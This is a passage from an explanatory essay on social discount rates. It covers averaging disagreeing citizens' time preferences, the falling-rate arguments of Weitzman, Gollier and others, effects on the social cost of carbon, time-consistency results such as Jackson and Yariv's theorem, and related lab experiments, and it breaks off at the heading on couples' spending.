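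The model fits best when the decision can't wait. If the town will learn the true rate the day after it decides, it would do better to wait a day. Building the barrier now has an expected net value of £84 million, compared with £134 million for waiting and then building only if the rate is 1%. Gollier noted in 2003 that an appraisal should include the value of waiting when the information will arrive fairly soon.

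### Uncertainty about growth

Gollier also reached a falling rate by a different route, which begins with the Ramsey rule, r = δ + μg. Uncertain growth gives cautious people a reason to save more, since a pound would be especially valuable if their descendants turned out to be poor. If growth varies around a known mean with standard deviation σ, and each year's shock is independent of the last, the rule becomes

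r = δ + μg - ½μ²σ².

The last term lowers the rate by the same amount at every horizon. With an elasticity of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.6%, the reduction is only 0.26 percentage points.

The rate falls with the horizon if the uncertainty is about something lasting, such as mean growth. Cropper and colleagues take those two values, set pure time preference to zero and suppose that mean growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 1.74% if growth is slow and 5.74% if it is fast. The average rate starts at 3.7% and falls to 2.4% over a century and 2% over 300 years.

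The arithmetic is the same as Weitzman's but has a firmer basis. We know how much people consume today, so we only need to average the marginal utility of people in the future. That average gives more weight to a world in which they are poor.

Gollier (2008) considered three other forms of lasting uncertainty (growth shocks that fade slowly, an economy that switches between good and bad regimes, and unknown volatility) and found that distant benefits should be discounted at a lower rate in every case. How much lower is much less clear. Cropper and colleagues report that in American data about 0.3 of one year's growth shock carries over to the next, which implies a very gradual decline in the rate. One estimate for Britain that leaves out the business cycle is 0.9. A lasting change in growth may happen only once or twice in a century, so historical data are a poor guide to how likely one is.

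In *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (2016), Gollier still criticises the simpler rule, arguing that averaging discount factors over future interest rates neglects the link between those rates and consumption. When growth shocks persist, low interest rates tend to coincide with times when people are poor and an extra pound is worth more. A plain average gives those cases too little weight, so the rate is too high. He concludes that no social preference within the standard theory of discounted expected utility generally supports the rule, though it can be right in special cases, such as when the elasticity is 1.

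Although Gollier is associated with the rising rate in the puzzle, he ended up recommending a steeper decline than many of his colleagues. In the Institut Louis Bachelier's *The valuation of long term investments and sustainable development*, he advises discounting safe benefits at twice the expected growth rate for horizons under twenty years, and at zero for horizons beyond a hundred. With growth of 1.5%, the rate would fall from 3% to zero.

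### What it does to the price of carbon

Carbon dioxide emitted now will cause damage for centuries, so the method of averaging makes a large difference to climate policy. The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the damage from one extra tonne. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated it separately for each of 79,273 people in 76 countries. They rescaled survey measures of each person's patience and attitude to risk to the range of experts' answers in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, then put the results into a standard model of the climate and the economy.

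If everyone had the average preferences, the social cost of carbon would be $5.4 per tonne. The average of the individual social costs is $30.5, which is 5.6 times as much. Dong and colleagues call the gap between the two figures the Weitzman premium. A tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $30.5 per tonne of carbon is roughly $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

The direction of this effect is expected from the mathematics, but its size is uncertain. Under other assumptions, the ratio ranges from 2.7 to 195. The highest figure comes from a model in which warming brings benefits at first and damage later. The average person's high discount rate then gives most weight to the early benefits, while the most patient respondents care mainly about the later damage.

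Dong and colleagues' estimate of the premium also depends heavily on how they rescale the most patient respondents' answers to get discount rates, which the original survey questions were not designed to measure. They do not allow pure time preference or the elasticity to go below zero, and the premium is larger in countries where more people have values of exactly zero.

They also find that younger people have a higher social cost of carbon than older people. Estimated pure time preference is about the same from age 15 to 65 and then rises, whereas in the pooled experiments older people were very slightly more patient. But the elasticity rises steadily with age, so some of the gap comes from how people value extra income for richer descendants, not from impatience.

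Respondents' preferences imply a median carbon price of $7 per tonne of carbon. A patient minority raises the average to $30.5, and about 77% of respondents fall below that average.

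## Does the argument still hold when citizens disagree rather than being unsure?

Averaging discount factors works the same way mathematically if 1% and 7% are two citizens' opinions, but it needs a different justification. Each rate's weight now reflects how much influence that citizen should have, which someone has to decide. If the government were instead unsure which rate is correct, the weight would be a probability that evidence could improve. How fast society's rate falls depends on what the citizens disagree about and whether they can divide the benefits among themselves or have to share them.

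### What later information can settle

Suppose the town plans to build a second flood barrier in thirty years. It will cost £100 million at that point and prevent £1 billion of damage seventy years later. If there is one true discount rate and the town learns it before building, it should build at a rate of 1%, when the benefit will be worth £497 million, and cancel at 7%, when it will be worth £7 million. Cancelling would be consistent over time, because the town could plan today to build only if the rate turns out to be 1%, and then follow that plan.

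If the two citizens differ only in how much weight they give the future, they or people like them will still differ in thirty years, and no figures on interest rates or growth will show that one of them was mistaken. Waiting a day raised the expected value of the first barrier by £50 million when the town was about to learn the true rate, but the town gains nothing by waiting if the citizens will go on disagreeing.

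Long, Zerbe and Davis, in *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals' Time Preferences*, reach Weitzman's formula without treating any rate as correct. They start from the usual test in cost-benefit analysis, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose each citizen receives half the first barrier's benefit, or £500 million in a hundred years, and pays half its cost, or £50 million. The patient citizen values the benefit at £184 million and gains £134 million, while the impatient one values it at £0.5 million and loses nearly £50 million. The patient citizen could cover that loss and still gain, so the barrier passes.

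Adding up the two valuations gives £184 million, the same as averaging the discount factors. But the two methods agree only if patience is unrelated to who benefits. The total would be £368 million if the whole benefit went to the patient citizen, and £0.9 million if it all went to the impatient one. Long and colleagues also warn that a project can pass this test and still be a poor use of money if another investment would earn more.

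### Are survey answers forecasts or values?

In *Positively gamma discounting*, Freeman and Groom show that the right way to combine the answers to Weitzman's survey depends on how the economists interpreted his question. If they were stating ethical views, surveying more of them would only show more precisely how much they disagree. If they were forecasting future interest rates, surveying more of them would improve the estimate of the true figure, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

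Suppose n people make unbiased, independent forecasts of the rate, with mean m and variance v. The variance of the error in their average is only v/n. With a large survey, the average rate for a horizon of t years is then approximately

m - vt/(2n).

The second term shrinks as the survey grows, so the rate becomes almost constant.

Suppose 2,000 citizens answer, half saying 1% and half 7%. If their answers are values that deserve equal weight, the average rate over a century is 1.69%, the same as with two citizens, and the barrier's benefit is worth £184 million. If their answers are independent forecasts, the average rate is 3.998% and the benefit is worth £18 million. The barrier is therefore worth building only if the answers are treated as values.

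Economists don't really make independent forecasts, since they read the same research and use similar models. Weitzman didn't ask respondents how they reached their answers, so nobody can estimate how closely their errors were related. Freeman and Groom therefore tried several assumptions about this relationship. In the most extreme, the 2,160 replies contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts. Under that assumption, the 400-year rate was still 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% when they treated the answers as values. They then valued several long-term projects, with the following results.

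| Project | Answers as values | Answers as 12 independent forecasts | Constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one tonne of carbon | $15.9 | $5.3 | $5.7 |
| Decommissioning old UK nuclear plants | £45.0bn | £37.6bn | £39.1bn |
| The same decommissioning costs, 50 years later | £13.4bn | £4.9bn | £5.3bn |
| Benefits of the first phase of the High Speed 2 railway | £21.0bn | £12.9bn | £14.0bn |

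Treating the answers as values triples the social cost of carbon, whereas treating them as forecasts gives figures within 10% of those at a constant 4% discount rate, even though the forecasts contain little independent information.

Weitzman's description of his survey doesn't settle whether the differences in rates reflect disagreement or uncertainty. *Discounting and Divergence of Opinion* (Jouini, Marin and Napp, 2008) quotes him calling the differences "fundamentally matters of judgment or opinion". But Long and colleagues point out that he also justified his weights by each rate's "probability of correctness".

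Most respondents' answers probably mixed forecasts with ethical judgments, since a recommended rate depends on both expected growth and ethics. For such answers, Freeman and Groom recommend treating only the parts that can be checked against events, such as growth, as forecasts. The resulting rate falls more slowly than Weitzman's. Our two citizens already agree about growth, so this adjustment leaves their disagreement unchanged.

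### When people can divide consumption among themselves

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, derived a falling rate from disagreement in a model without uncertainty. Each person has a constant rate of pure time preference and cares about their own consumption. Society has a given amount to consume each year and divides it efficiently, so that no other division would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Impatient people consume more early on and patient people consume more later, much as if the patient had lent to the impatient.

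Let person i have pure time preference δᵢ, consumption cᵢ and a utility function uᵢ, and let λᵢ be the weight that society gives to this person's lifetime wellbeing. Sharing is efficient when an extra pound at date t adds the same weighted wellbeing whoever gets it:

λᵢe^(-δᵢt)uᵢ′(cᵢ) = p(t) for every i.

If this failed, society could raise the total by moving a pound from one person to another. Now define

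Tᵢ = -uᵢ′(cᵢ)/uᵢ″(cᵢ),

which measures how willing person i is to accept ups and downs in consumption. Economists also call it risk tolerance, since the same curvature of the utility function determines how people feel about gambles. Let ρ be the yearly rate at which p(t) falls when total consumption stays level. This is society's rate of impatience. Comparing the growth rates of the two sides of the first equation gives

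yearly change in cᵢ = Tᵢ(ρ - δᵢ).

A person's consumption therefore rises if they are more patient than society as a whole and falls if they are less patient. When the total is level, these changes must add up to zero, so

ρ = ΣTᵢδᵢ / ΣTᵢ.

Society's rate of impatience is the average of the individual rates, weighted by each person's risk tolerance. For example, if the patient person in a pair cannot tolerate any change in consumption, only the impatient person's consumption will change when income moves between dates, so the pair should use the impatient person's rate.

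Suppose our two citizens' rates of pure time preference, zero and 6%, describe how they want to spread their own consumption over time. They have equal weights and the same elasticity of marginal utility, so each person's risk tolerance is proportional to their consumption. The table gives the patient citizen's share of total consumption and society's rate of impatience for two values of the elasticity.

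| Years | Patient share (elasticity 1) | Society's impatience (elasticity 1) | Patient share (elasticity 2) | Society's impatience (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.00% | 50% | 3.00% |
| 30 | 86% | 0.85% | 71% | 1.73% |
| 50 | 95% | 0.28% | 82% | 1.09% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.01% | 95% | 0.28% |

With an elasticity of 1, adding the 1% for growth gives the same forward rates as averaging discount factors: 1.85% at 30 years and 1.01% at 100 years. With an elasticity of 2, people are more reluctant to let their consumption change, so the patient citizen's share grows more slowly and society's impatience takes longer to fall.

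Efficient sharing also removes the disagreement about small projects that yield ordinary consumption. With an elasticity of 1, both citizens would value an extra pound in a hundred years at 18p today. The impatient citizen agrees because someone left with a quarter of 1% of society's consumption would value another pound highly.

The rate falls because patient people's consumption grows and their risk tolerance grows with it, which gives them more weight in the average. This requires decreasing absolute risk aversion, which means that people mind a gamble of a fixed size, say £1,000, less as they get richer. Most economists think this is realistic. If risk tolerance didn't depend on consumption, the weights would never change and society's rate would stay constant. If people became less tolerant of risk as they got richer, the rate would rise.

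How sharply the rate falls depends on how much people value steady consumption. Gollier and Zeckhauser give an example of two people with rates of 5% and 20% and an elasticity of only 0.1. Neither minds large swings in consumption, so the impatient person consumes nearly everything at first and the patient one nearly everything later. Society's rate stays close to 20% for about nine years and then drops quickly to about 5%.

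Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, extended the model to a group that also decides how much to save, for example by leaving fish in the sea or investing in machinery. Society's rate of impatience again approaches the lowest individual rate. In the long-run steady state, the most patient person consumes everything.

Even a tiny difference in patience eventually leaves the impatient citizen with almost no share of consumption, though this can take a long time. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, the impatient citizen's share falls to 1% after 77 years if the rates differ by six percentage points, and after about 4,600 years if they differ by a tenth of a point. Someone might accept such a plan for their own old age, but it is harder to accept on behalf of grandchildren, who would inherit the low share without having enjoyed the early consumption. Gollier and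 Zeckhauser assume that everyone can commit to the whole plan at the start, so the grandchildren cannot object in their model.

### When everyone has to share the same good

People can't divide a flood barrier or a stable climate among themselves. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, compares a meadow with a fishing ground. A village can split the meadow into plots and let each owner decide how heavily to graze. Fish swim across any boundary, so the villagers have to agree on a total catch. They could issue tradable quotas and let the market price them, but someone would first have to decide how many to issue, and that depends on how patient the village as a whole should be.

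If everyone receives the same consumption from the shared good and gets the same wellbeing from it, a planner who adds up the citizens' weighted wellbeing will use the discount factor Σλᵢe^(-δᵢt), where the weights λᵢ add up to one. The rate of impatience is then

ρ(t) = Σλᵢδᵢe^(-δᵢt) / Σλᵢe^(-δᵢt).

With a shared good, the formula for society's impatience no longer includes risk tolerance, because nobody's share can grow at another person's expense. For our two citizens, society's impatience after 30 years is 0.85% whatever the elasticity. With private consumption and an elasticity of 2, it would be 1.73%. A government that used the private formula for a shared good would therefore discount the future too heavily, judged by the weights it chose itself.

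In this case the impatient citizen never ends up with nothing, because both citizens enjoy the same barrier or the same climate. But after a century of sharing, the patient citizen would still want more investment and the impatient one less. The falling rate is the planner's compromise, which neither citizen would choose alone.

Most public projects fall between the two cases, because people share the benefits but pay for them out of private income. The patient citizen values half of the barrier's benefit at £184 million, so that citizen would gain even after paying the whole £100 million. The impatient citizen would then have no reason to object. But to arrange this, the government would need to know how patient each person was, and everyone would have a reason to claim to be impatient.

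### Differences in beliefs as well as patience

Jouini and colleagues let people disagree about growth and differ in patience. They imagine a market in which people can trade consumption across time and bet on how the economy will turn out. If the elasticity is 1, society's discount factor is an average of the discount factors each person would recommend, as in Weitzman's method, but the weights are generally unequal. Each person's weight is proportional to their wealth multiplied by their rate of pure time preference.

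Impatient people get extra weight because they consume more of their wealth today. With an elasticity of 1, someone whose pure time preference is 6% spends 6% of their wealth each year, while an equally rich person at 1% spends 1%. The impatient person therefore consumes six times as much today and gets six times the weight. If both expect growth of 1%, £1 billion in a century is worth £20 million today with these weights and £68 million with equal ones. Averaging discount factors equally is therefore right only if wealth times impatience is the same for everyone, or if the government deliberately departs from the market's weights, as one that gives every citizen one vote might well want to.

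When people disagree about future growth, the most patient person doesn't necessarily determine the rate for the distant future. Suppose one person has a pure time preference of 1% and expects growth of 3%, while another has 2% and expects 0.5%. With an elasticity of 1, and ignoring the small adjustment for risk, their discount rates are 4% and 2.5%. Over longer horizons, society's rate approaches the 2.5% of the second person, who is less patient but more pessimistic about growth.

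At other elasticities, society's discount factor can differ from any simple average of individual ones. Disagreement about growth makes the discount rate higher than the matching average would imply if the elasticity is above 1, and lower if it is below 1. In one case with an elasticity below 1, the rate rises with the horizon before it falls. The gap disappears in the very long run, but Jouini and colleagues find that it can matter for centuries.

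In their model, the two kinds of disagreement also develop differently. Suppose two people are equally patient, but one has accurate beliefs about growth and the other is too pessimistic. The pessimist keeps losing bets, and their share of consumption almost certainly shrinks towards zero. Future short-term interest rates therefore approach those that the accurate person would expect. Yet today's rate for very distant safe benefits still approaches the pessimist's, because the pessimist has bet on futures in which people are poor. Those futures are unlikely, but an extra pound would be so valuable in them that they largely determine the rate. Growth figures can gradually expose a mistaken belief, but they can't show that anyone is too impatient.

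### Should a government average ethical views at all?

The main argument for doing so comes from *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, also by Heal and Millner. They compare the choice of pure time preference to views on abortion or the death penalty, and argue that economists should not impose their own value on everyone else. They would instead weight each value by the share of people who hold it.

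They applied their formula to the dispute between Stern, who used a pure time preference rate of 0.1%, and Nordhaus, who used 1.5%. With equal weights and an elasticity of 2, the formula gives a rate that starts at 0.8% and falls to about 0.56% after a century and 0.38% after two. The resulting social cost of carbon lies between Stern's and Nordhaus's for every elasticity from 1 to 3. The compromise matters even at an elasticity of 3, where Stern's rate gives a social cost of carbon 74% higher than Nordhaus's.

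Heal and Millner derived this rate from the formula for private consumption, which gives people with high discount rates more to consume now and people with low rates more later. That makes sense if the rates describe personal impatience. But someone who thinks the government should give less weight to later generations isn't asking for a larger personal share of today's consumption. The formula for a shared good seems more suitable for opinions about what everyone should do together, and with an elasticity of 2 it would make the rate fall faster.

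A deeper objection is that people should argue about ethical views rather than average them. Someone who says that discounting later wellbeing is unjust has given a reason, and giving their view half the weight doesn't answer it. Averaging also treats a considered position and a passing hunch alike. In their 2013 paper, Heal and Millner compare calling someone's discount rate incorrect to calling a preference for whisky over wine incorrect. The comparison makes the objection look stronger, because people don't normally owe one another reasons for what they drink, but a government owes its citizens reasons for neglecting a nuclear waste site.

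Averaging can also hide the different reasons philosophers and economists give for their rates. Nesje and colleagues' survey, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among philosophers for a social discount rate of 2%, which most economists also favour. An average of about 2% would hide this difference in reasoning, which might matter a great deal in another decision.

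Heal and Millner reply that debate can refine people's views but probably won't make them agree. They cite the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who wrote that even vigorous examination "can still leave conflicting arguments that are not eliminated by impartial scrutiny". On this view, citizens should debate first, and the government should then aggregate the views that still differ, because it has to decide either way whether to build the barrier.

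This reply seems right, but it shows only that a government needs some way to decide when argument doesn't produce agreement, not that it should use a weighted average. Freeman and Groom note that several plausible rules, including majority voting, would pick the median rate instead, and a constant median rate wouldn't fall as the horizon lengthens. The reply also leaves open how much weight each person's rate should get. In their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom observe that later researchers have questioned Weitzman's decision to count every expert equally. Giving each citizen equal weight is easier to defend on democratic grounds, but it still leaves out the people who will live behind the barrier in a hundred years.

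## Why does a government that averages citizens' rates reverse its own plans?

Suppose the government values each option at the simple average of the present values its two citizens assign to it, a rule called linear aggregation. A developer offers the town £100 million for a piece of land in year 30, or £130 million if the town waits until year 40. Both citizens would share whatever the money buys, and the town doesn't have to commit until year 30. The table shows the value of each option in millions of pounds, as seen from today and from year 30.

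| Viewpoint | Sell in year 30 | Sell in year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient citizen, today | 74.1 | 87.1 |
| Impatient citizen, today | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Average, today | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Patient citizen, in year 30 | 100 | 117.6 |
| Impatient citizen, in year 30 | 100 | 64.6 |
| Average, in year 30 | 100 | 91.1 |

Today the government plans to wait for the higher price, but in year 30, with the same citizens, rates and weights, it prefers to sell immediately.

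The government reverses its plan because the sizes of the citizens' stakes change over time, even though their preferences don't. The patient citizen always wanted to wait, and the impatient one always wanted the earlier sale. Valued in year 30, waiting would gain the patient citizen £17.6 million and cost the impatient one £35.4 million. Valued today, the gain is £13.1 million and the loss only £4.3 million, because the impatient citizen discounts it so heavily. As the earlier sale date approaches, the loss grows faster than the gain. The two are equal about 11.6 years before that date, so a government that kept checking its plan would abandon it in year 18.

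Waiting ten years for an extra £30 million earns 2.6% a year. Today the government discounts years 30 to 40 at an average of 1.7%, so waiting looks worthwhile. When year 30 arrives, the government restarts its schedule and discounts the same ten years at 3.6%, so waiting no longer looks worthwhile. A falling schedule wouldn't cause this reversal if the government kept the 1.7% it originally assigned to those calendar years.

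Reversals can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the town has agreed to sell for £100 million in year 30. Today the government would pay the developer up to £4.4 million to switch to the later, larger payment. In year 30 it would accept anything above £91.1 million to switch back. If it pays £4 million today and then settles for £92 million in year 30, both citizens will wish it had kept the original contract.

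### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Economists have often treated three separate properties of a planner's preferences as one. Time consistency means that the plan the planner judges best today will still be its choice later if nothing unexpected happens. Time invariance means that the planner ranks options the same way at every date, provided the payoffs are the same distance away each time. Stationarity means that, at any single date, delaying two options by the same amount doesn't change which one the planner prefers.

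The land sale shows how they differ. Imagine that the developer also offers £100 million today or £130 million in ten years.

| Date of decision | Options | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Today | £100 million today or £130 million in year 10 | £100 million |
| Today | £100 million in year 30 or £130 million in year 40 | £130 million |
| Year 30 | £100 million in year 30 or £130 million in year 40 | £100 million |

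With fixed weights, the government is time invariant, which requires the same choice in the first and last rows. It is neither stationary, which would require the same choice in the first two rows, nor time consistent, which would require the same choice in the last two.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, define the properties for whole streams of consumption. Let V_h(c) be the value the planner puts on a future stream c after a history h, and let (a, c) be a stream that gives a this year and continues with c from next year. For all histories and streams:

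- Time consistency: V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, c′) exactly when V_(h,a)(c) ≥ V_(h,a)(c′).
- Time invariance: V_h(c) ≥ V_h(c′) exactly when V_(h,a)(c) ≥ V_(h,a)(c′).
- Stationarity: V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, c′) exactly when V_h(c) ≥ V_h(c′).

The definitions contain only three comparisons, and each property holds when two of them always agree. If two of the properties hold, all three comparisons agree, so the third property holds too. Yoram Halevy pointed this out in 2015 for choices between single payments. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, notes that economists have often overlooked the distinction between stationarity and time consistency.

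A planner can be time consistent without being stationary. Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, give the example of someone who would rather have one apple on their 21st birthday than two the day after, but would wait a day for two on any other date. This person can plan for the birthday years ahead and keep to the plan.

Someone who discounts at a constant rate has all three properties, so their choices can't show whether they would want a government to be time consistent or time invariant if it could not be both.

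### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein noticed in the 1960s that it is hard to find one constant discount rate for a society whose members have different rates. In 2011 Stéphane Zuber studied a general version of the problem, in which each person has their own stream of consumption. He proved that a planner can have stationary preferences and respect unanimous wishes only if everyone discounts at the same rate.

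Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved a related result for people who share a common stream, as the users of a flood barrier do. The journal version (2015) reaches the same conclusion. Citizen i values a stream of consumption c₁, c₂, … at

Uᵢ = Σ βᵢ^t uᵢ(c_t),

where βᵢ is a constant yearly discount factor between 0 and 1, and uᵢ is a smooth, increasing utility function. The planner also has a smooth function for valuing streams, which must satisfy two conditions:

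- Unanimity: if every citizen prefers one stream to another, so does the planner.
- Time consistency, in Jackson and Yariv's sense: putting the same year of consumption in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking, and neither does altering any stretch of years in which the streams are identical.

Under these conditions, the planner must discount at one citizen's rate. If everyone with that rate also has the same utility function, the planner adopts their ranking of streams and ignores everyone else. Economists call this dictatorship, although the "dictator" needn't hold any power and could be a different citizen if the society's preferences were different.

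The proof starts from a 1960 result by Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a planner who meets the time consistency condition must use a single constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv then show that a planner whose constant rate matches no citizen's own will sometimes overrule a unanimous wish. This is easy to see for a rate lower than everyone's, since the planner will sometimes accept a delay that all the citizens think too long. If the rate is higher than everyone's, the planner will sometimes reject a delay that all the citizens would accept.

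A compromise such as 4% has a less obvious flaw, which is that it can lead the government to reject a project both citizens want. Suppose a project pays our two citizens' town £5 million now, costs it £100 million in fifty years and pays it £200 million in a hundred years. The project is worth £17.9 million to the patient citizen, who cares about the distant payoff. It is worth £2.2 million to the impatient citizen, because the £5 million comes straight away and the later cost hardly matters to them. But at 4% it is worth minus £4.9 million, so the government would reject it.

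The algebra shows why this can happen. If x is the discount factor over fifty years, the project is worth

5 - 100x + 200x²,

which is a U-shaped curve. It is below zero at constant rates between about 1.6% and 5.8%, while the citizens' own rates lie on either side of the dip. For a compromise closer to 1% or 7%, one can choose three payments that give a narrower dip in the right place. A project with payments at only two dates gives a straight line, which can't be positive at both ends and negative in between. That is why the theorem needs at least three dates.

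The last step uses similar examples to show that the planner must also share the utility function of the citizen whose rate it adopts. If all citizens have the same discount rate, the planner can use that rate and average their utility functions, which takes everyone into account and satisfies both conditions.

Jackson and Yariv also show that a planner who wants to avoid averaging has few alternatives. Suppose all citizens have the same utility function and the planner may choose any discount factor for each year. Then, under a technical condition on the range of that function, a planner who respects unanimity must use a weighted average of the citizens' discount factors. Unless one citizen's rate gets all the weight, the planner's rate falls as the horizon lengthens.

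If citizens' yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give to a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t). Psychologists use this hyperbolic curve to describe people who give in to immediate temptation. A group can therefore look impulsive even if every member discounts at a constant rate.

### Weights that change over time

Millner and Heal accept the mathematics but think that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too strong. The planner's valuation in the theorem does not depend on the date, so the planner ranks streams the same way every year. The definition therefore combines stationarity with time invariance. Jackson and Yariv themselves remark that the definition is similar to keeping to one's plans when the planner evaluates streams the same way in each period. A planner that may evaluate streams differently as time passes can take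 several citizens into account and still keep to its plans.

To do so, it has to change the citizens' weights. Suppose the planner compares two streams that are identical this year and differ from next year on. This year's consumption cancels out, so the ranking depends on the sum of wᵢβᵢ times the value that each citizen will put on the rest of the stream next year. When next year comes, the planner will rank the streams in the same way if each citizen's new weight is proportional to wᵢβᵢ. Repeating this for τ years and rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives

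wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0)βᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)βⱼ^τ.

Before the rescaling, each citizen's weight shrinks at that citizen's own discount rate, so the patient citizen's weight rises from 50% today to 65% in year 10, 86% in year 30 and 95% in year 50. With the year-30 weights, waiting for the later land sale is worth 0.86 × £117.6 million + 0.14 × £64.6 million, or about £110 million, more than the £100 million on offer. The ratio between the two options is the same as it is today, so the government has no reason to change its plan.

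Millner and Heal point out that a planner can reach the same decisions with constant weights if it counts each person's lifetime wellbeing from year 0, including years that have already passed. Nobody can change those past years, so they don't affect comparisons between future options. But the planner still discounts wellbeing in year 30 by thirty years, as it did at the start.

The drawback is that the government's choices depend on how much time has passed since year 0. Today it would take £100 million at once instead of £130 million in ten years. Offered the same choice in year 30, it would wait, even though no citizen has become more patient. It would also have to use the new weights for projects nobody had thought of in year 0, because using different weights for old and new projects would give conflicting answers about how to spend the same money. If the town had adopted the rule thirty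 years later, the impatient citizen would have a weight of 50% in year 30 instead of 14%.

In the long run, the most patient citizen has almost all the weight. Alcalá derives the same formula from a model where people pool their savings and divide consumption efficiently. Their weights change in this way without a separate requirement of time consistency. The same process leaves impatient people with a shrinking share of consumption in Gollier and Zeckhauser's model.

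### The twins and the oil deposit

Whether such changing weights are fair depends on who the citizens are. Millner and Heal describe identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, but they are equally wealthy and the planner divides the money equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share. She might have £100,000 left, for example, while Bertha has £400,000.

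A time-invariant planner revisiting the twins would take £150,000 from Bertha and give it to Ada, because the twins deserve equal weight and the past can't be changed, while a time-consistent planner would leave the money where it is. Millner and Heal expect most people to agree with the second planner, since Ada has already benefited from her spending and Bertha shouldn't lose money for being careful. Bertha would also have less reason to save if she expected the transfer.

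The case is convincing, but it is less helpful for goods that people share. Ada's smaller weight at 70 reflects money she has already enjoyed, but in the land example the two citizens consume the same things for thirty years and the impatient one's weight still falls to 14%. The lifetime interpretation justifies this only if a person's wellbeing in year 30 counts for less in their life because they once discounted it. A discount rate describes how someone ranks future options. Millner and Heal themselves show that it doesn't determine how well that person's life has gone at any given date, so the impatient citizen could reasonably object to the smaller weight.

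They think fixed weights describe decisions by successive generations more realistically. In their example, a country discovers an oil deposit large enough to provide income for generations, and invests the income in public goods that benefit all citizens equally. Some citizens want to discount the interests of later generations heavily, and others only a little. The people alive in each period decide how much oil to extract.

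In principle, the country could make time-consistent plans by adding up the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who has lived or will live there, weighted by when they were born. But the living would have to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter, which Millner and Heal consider unlikely. More probably, each generation will compromise between its own members' opinions. If every generation contains the same mix of opinions and gives them the same weights, its preferences will be time invariant, and it may overturn the previous generation's plans.

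In the land sale, a new pair of citizens with discount rates of 1% and 7% would therefore choose the £100 million in year 30. The impatient newcomer is unlikely to accept a weight of only 14% because an earlier impatient citizen discounted the future heavily. The government would keep to the original plan only if patient citizens had at least 67% of the weight by then, for example because patience had become more common.

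Millner and Heal explicitly present this as a prediction about how people behave, not as an argument that fixed weights are right. The prediction is plausible, but if it is correct, the changing weights that would keep a government to its plan are least likely to survive in the long-term decisions for which discounting matters most.

### What people choose on behalf of others

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv tested how people combine other people's discount rates. Sixty subjects at a laboratory in Los Angeles each made 38 choices that determined payments to groups of three. The experimenters assigned each group member a discount factor, and a lower factor made a payment one period later worth less money to that member. Nobody had to wait for the money, so nobody's real patience mattered.

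In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 per period and the second had one of 0.9. The third member always received 80 cents. The payoffs in cents were as follows.

| Option | Impatient member | Patient member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
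| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

Someone who maximises the total payment will choose 105 now over 160 later, but will choose the 160 when both payments are delayed by one period. More than a third of the subjects did this. Across all such pairs, 75% of subjects showed this bias towards the present, and only one of the 60 made the same choices with and without the delay. The others were biased towards the future or switched in both directions. Just under a third of subjects acted as if they cared only about the total payment. The rest also seemed to dislike inequality, though most gave it little weight.

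Jackson and Yariv describe nearly all their subjects as time inconsistent. Millner and Heal object that each subject made only one-off choices, as if from a single date. The experiment compared the choices in the first two rows of the land-sale table but did not include the third, so it tested only stationarity. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have to let the first period pass, pay the group what it was due, and then ask the subject to choose again.

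This objection seems right. Anyone who takes both members' discount factors into account should violate stationarity in some choices, even a planner who would later adjust the weights and keep to the plan. The experiment is good evidence that people compromise between different rates roughly as linear aggregation describes, but it can't show whether they would reverse their decisions.

### Groups that meet again

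In an experiment in France, Denant-Boemont and colleagues had the same 60 people attend three sessions, four weeks apart. Participants said how much money at an earlier date they would value as much as €100 at a later one. In groups of five, they also answered this question about €500 to be shared equally. Each group held four anonymous straw polls and then took the median of its members' final answers. By asking about the same pair of dates in successive sessions, the experimenters could test time consistency directly.

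The groups showed no significant violation of any of the three properties, whereas individuals deviated on several measures. The groups were also much more patient. They valued a later payment as much as an earlier one in 81% of their decisions, compared with 42% for individuals.

This high patience probably explains the consistency. A group that doesn't discount at all over four weeks will give the same answer in every session, as most of the groups did. The straw polls seem to have drawn members towards an obvious shared answer, so their different discount rates had little effect on the decision. Discussion probably wouldn't have the same effect on people who disagree about nuclear waste or the climate.

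Denant-Boemont and colleagues also calculated what a planner would have chosen by averaging the individual answers, for the nine groups with complete data. This simulated planner was time inconsistent on one of two measures. But the deviation was only about 4%, and it was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, because the planner became more patient as the payment approached. The individuals showed a similar deviation, so the planner's may have come from their answers rather than from the averaging.

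### Couples' spending

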